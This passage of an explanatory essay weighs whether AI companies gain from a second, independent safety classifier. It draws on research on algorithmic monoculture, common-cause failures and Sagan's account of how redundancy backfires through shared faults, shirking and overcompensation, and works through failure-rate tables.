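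Their proof starts with the candidates whom the firms would hire under the best possible arrangement. When the firms choose for themselves, earlier firms may already have taken some of these candidates. If those taken account for at least half of the best arrangement's total value, the firms have already hired at least half of that total. If not, the values that each firm could expect from switching alone to the advice it would use in the best arrangement add up to more than half of the total. Since no firm gains by switching alone, the firms must already be hiring at least that much value.

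Hiring differs from screening, because companies that screen requests do not compete for the same ones. Suppose ten companies each need a classifier. A shared one fails on 4% of new attacks, while separate ones would each fail on 5%, independently of one another:

| | Average number of companies that fail | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared classifier | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
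| Separate classifiers | 0.5 | 0.40 | about 1 in 10 trillion |

The better arrangement depends on the harm. If an attacker wants dangerous information and needs to get it only once, the shared classifier is ten times safer. If the companies are banks and the greatest danger is that all their systems fail on the same day, separate classifiers may be better. Expected harm would be lower with separate classifiers if ten simultaneous failures were more than 25% worse than ten failures on different days. But each bank reduces its own failures by choosing the shared classifier, so all ten may choose it even though they would be safer as a group with separate ones. Giving every bank the same well-chosen pair would not solve this, because an attack that defeated the pair at one bank would defeat it at all of them.

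In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think that critics have exaggerated the dangers of sharing an algorithm. They object that the case for separate algorithms usually assumes independent errors, which is unrealistic for both people and algorithms. They also argue that if everyone relies on one algorithm, a firm can profit by finding good candidates that the algorithm overlooks. A shared algorithm can also combine several others. In their hiring simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared average of all the firms' estimates did best, separate estimates came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They acknowledge that combining algorithms may cost too much.

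The argument about profit is weaker for safeguards because a firm that hires an overlooked candidate keeps the benefit, while a bank that makes a simultaneous failure less likely shares most of the benefit with other banks and the public. AI systems may also be slow to start making different choices, even when they are rewarded for it. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models kept making similar choices in games that rewarded being different, whereas people learned to differ. In the paper's own simulated freight market, the AI agents made nearly the same choices at first, but whether they kept doing so depended on the market's rules.

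Some companies have few models to choose from. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, warned that generative AI depends on a small number of suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud computing and pre-trained models. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the FSB's report found that financial firms often have to rely on these suppliers' models or do without generative AI. The danger was still limited then, because the report also found that firms apparently made little use of generative AI for critical functions, according to QA Financial's *G20 finance body warns of deepening software risks*. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, called on financial institutions to ensure that their critical outside suppliers were resilient.

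A bank that buys a backup from a different maker may therefore still depend on the same cloud provider for both models. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, from NASA's archive, states that no number of backups can make the chance of total failure lower than the chance of an event that disables them all.

### How a second safeguard can change the failure rates

Limited liability changes how much the owners lose when a system fails, and monoculture makes what is best for each company differ from what is best for all of them together. Neither changes how often a given system fails, but people's reactions to a second safeguard can, even though the diversification theorems treat failure probabilities as fixed.

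After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, gave three reasons why extra guards could make the facilities less secure.

The first is that an added component can itself cause all the others to fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of a jumbo jet on which 40% of engine failures, such as those that start a fire, destroy the other engines. If each engine fails with probability 0.1 and the plane can fly on one, the chance of losing the plane is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for its 777. A second classifier could have a similar effect if a fault in it crashed the software that ran both.

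Such connections can be hard to foresee. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells an example from a book by Sagan. The United States kept a B-52 bomber flying near its early-warning radar base at Thule in Greenland so that, if the base stopped reporting, the crew could check whether an attack had destroyed it. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the base, the United States might have mistaken the accident for a nuclear attack.

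Sagan's second reason is shirking. Unlike engines, people are aware of one another and may take less care if they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this is partly why more than 100 reviewers failed to notice that switches on NASA's Genesis spacecraft were apparently upside down. Adding a second classifier does not itself make the first less accurate, but the first one's developers or the staff who review its decisions might take less care.

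In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) models checkers who dislike effort and are penalized only if all of them miss an error. Adding a checker always makes the others less careful, but the effect on the group's reliability depends on how quickly extra care gets harder. Suppose one reviewer working alone misses 5% of errors, and halving a miss rate always takes the same extra effort. If a second reviewer joins, each relaxes until they miss about 22%, and together they still miss 5%. If low miss rates are harder to achieve, with effort inversely proportional to the miss rate, each misses about 14% and together they miss 1.8%. If extra care gets harder more slowly than in the first case, the second reviewer makes the group less reliable. A company could remove this incentive to shirk by holding each reviewer responsible for their own misses, including those the other catches.

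The third reason is overcompensation, which means taking more risks because a system seems safer. Sagan cites research that found child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. Farnam Street quotes an account of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. According to the account, managers who had wanted to postpone the launch changed their minds when an official reminded them that each joint had a second seal. The cold disabled both seals. Other explanations of the launch decision emphasise schedule pressure or NASA's habit of accepting known risks, so the case is not clear evidence of overcompensation.

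These effects may be harmless separately but dangerous together. Suppose a company with one classifier that misses 5% of harmful requests adds an independent one with the same miss rate:

| What happens when the company adds the second classifier | Harmful requests | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| No second classifier | 10,000 | 500 |
| Nobody changes their behaviour | 10,000 | 25 |
| A new shared fault disables both on 1% of requests | 10,000 | about 125 |
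| Less careful staff let each miss rate rise to 10% | 10,000 | 100 |
| The company offers a riskier service that attracts more attacks | 40,000 | 100 |
| All three | 40,000 | 796 |

With any one of the three effects alone, the second classifier would still be well worth having, but with all three, more harmful requests get through than before the company added it.

Norman adds that dedicated workers bypass safeguards that stop them from doing their jobs, for example by propping locked doors open. Classifiers that make different errors block more harmless requests in total, so staff may be more tempted to switch one off.

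### Replies to Sagan

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect one another's performance but replies that this only shows that planning must be careful. Extra guards may still improve security, as Sagan acknowledges. They can even make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay if there were more of them. A larger force can also assign two people to each critical task, so that no insider works alone.

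Bunn also shows how much Sagan's conclusion depends on an assumption about shirking. In Sagan's model, one guard is 75% effective and each new guard subtracts 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 each time. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails, and they fail independently, the force's overall effectiveness is:

| Number of guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's alternative |
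|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Bunn considers the second pattern more plausible because many facilities employ large numbers of guards, and experienced managers presumably would not do so if six were useless. Neither pattern comes from measurements. The difference between them matters little to a company adding its first backup, since a second guard helps under both.

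Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a simulation where managers hire more guards whenever security seems too low. The results support two of them. When hiring more guards let in more infiltrators and managers' capacity to supervise did not grow, security rose and then fell. Shirking alone wasted effort without reducing security, but it worsened infiltration because managers hired more guards to compensate.

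Overcompensation alone did not reduce security in the simulation, because managers cut back on risky work when they noticed a problem. But it kept the facilities close to the limit of what their guards could protect, which left them vulnerable to infiltration. A company with two classifiers may not cut back in the same way, since it gets no alert when both miss a request.

The simulation's results depend on its assumptions and don't measure how often real organisations behave this way. For example, Ghaffarzadegan assumes that shirking never reduces a guard's effectiveness below 55%, so a large enough force can always make up for it. That would not be true if effectiveness could fall to zero, as Sagan assumes.

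Bunn recommends collecting better evidence from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a facility. An AI company could similarly have testers attack its screening before and after it adds a second classifier. The later tests should wait until staff have had time to adjust to the backup, and they should be unannounced, because guards who know they are being tested may be less likely to shirk.
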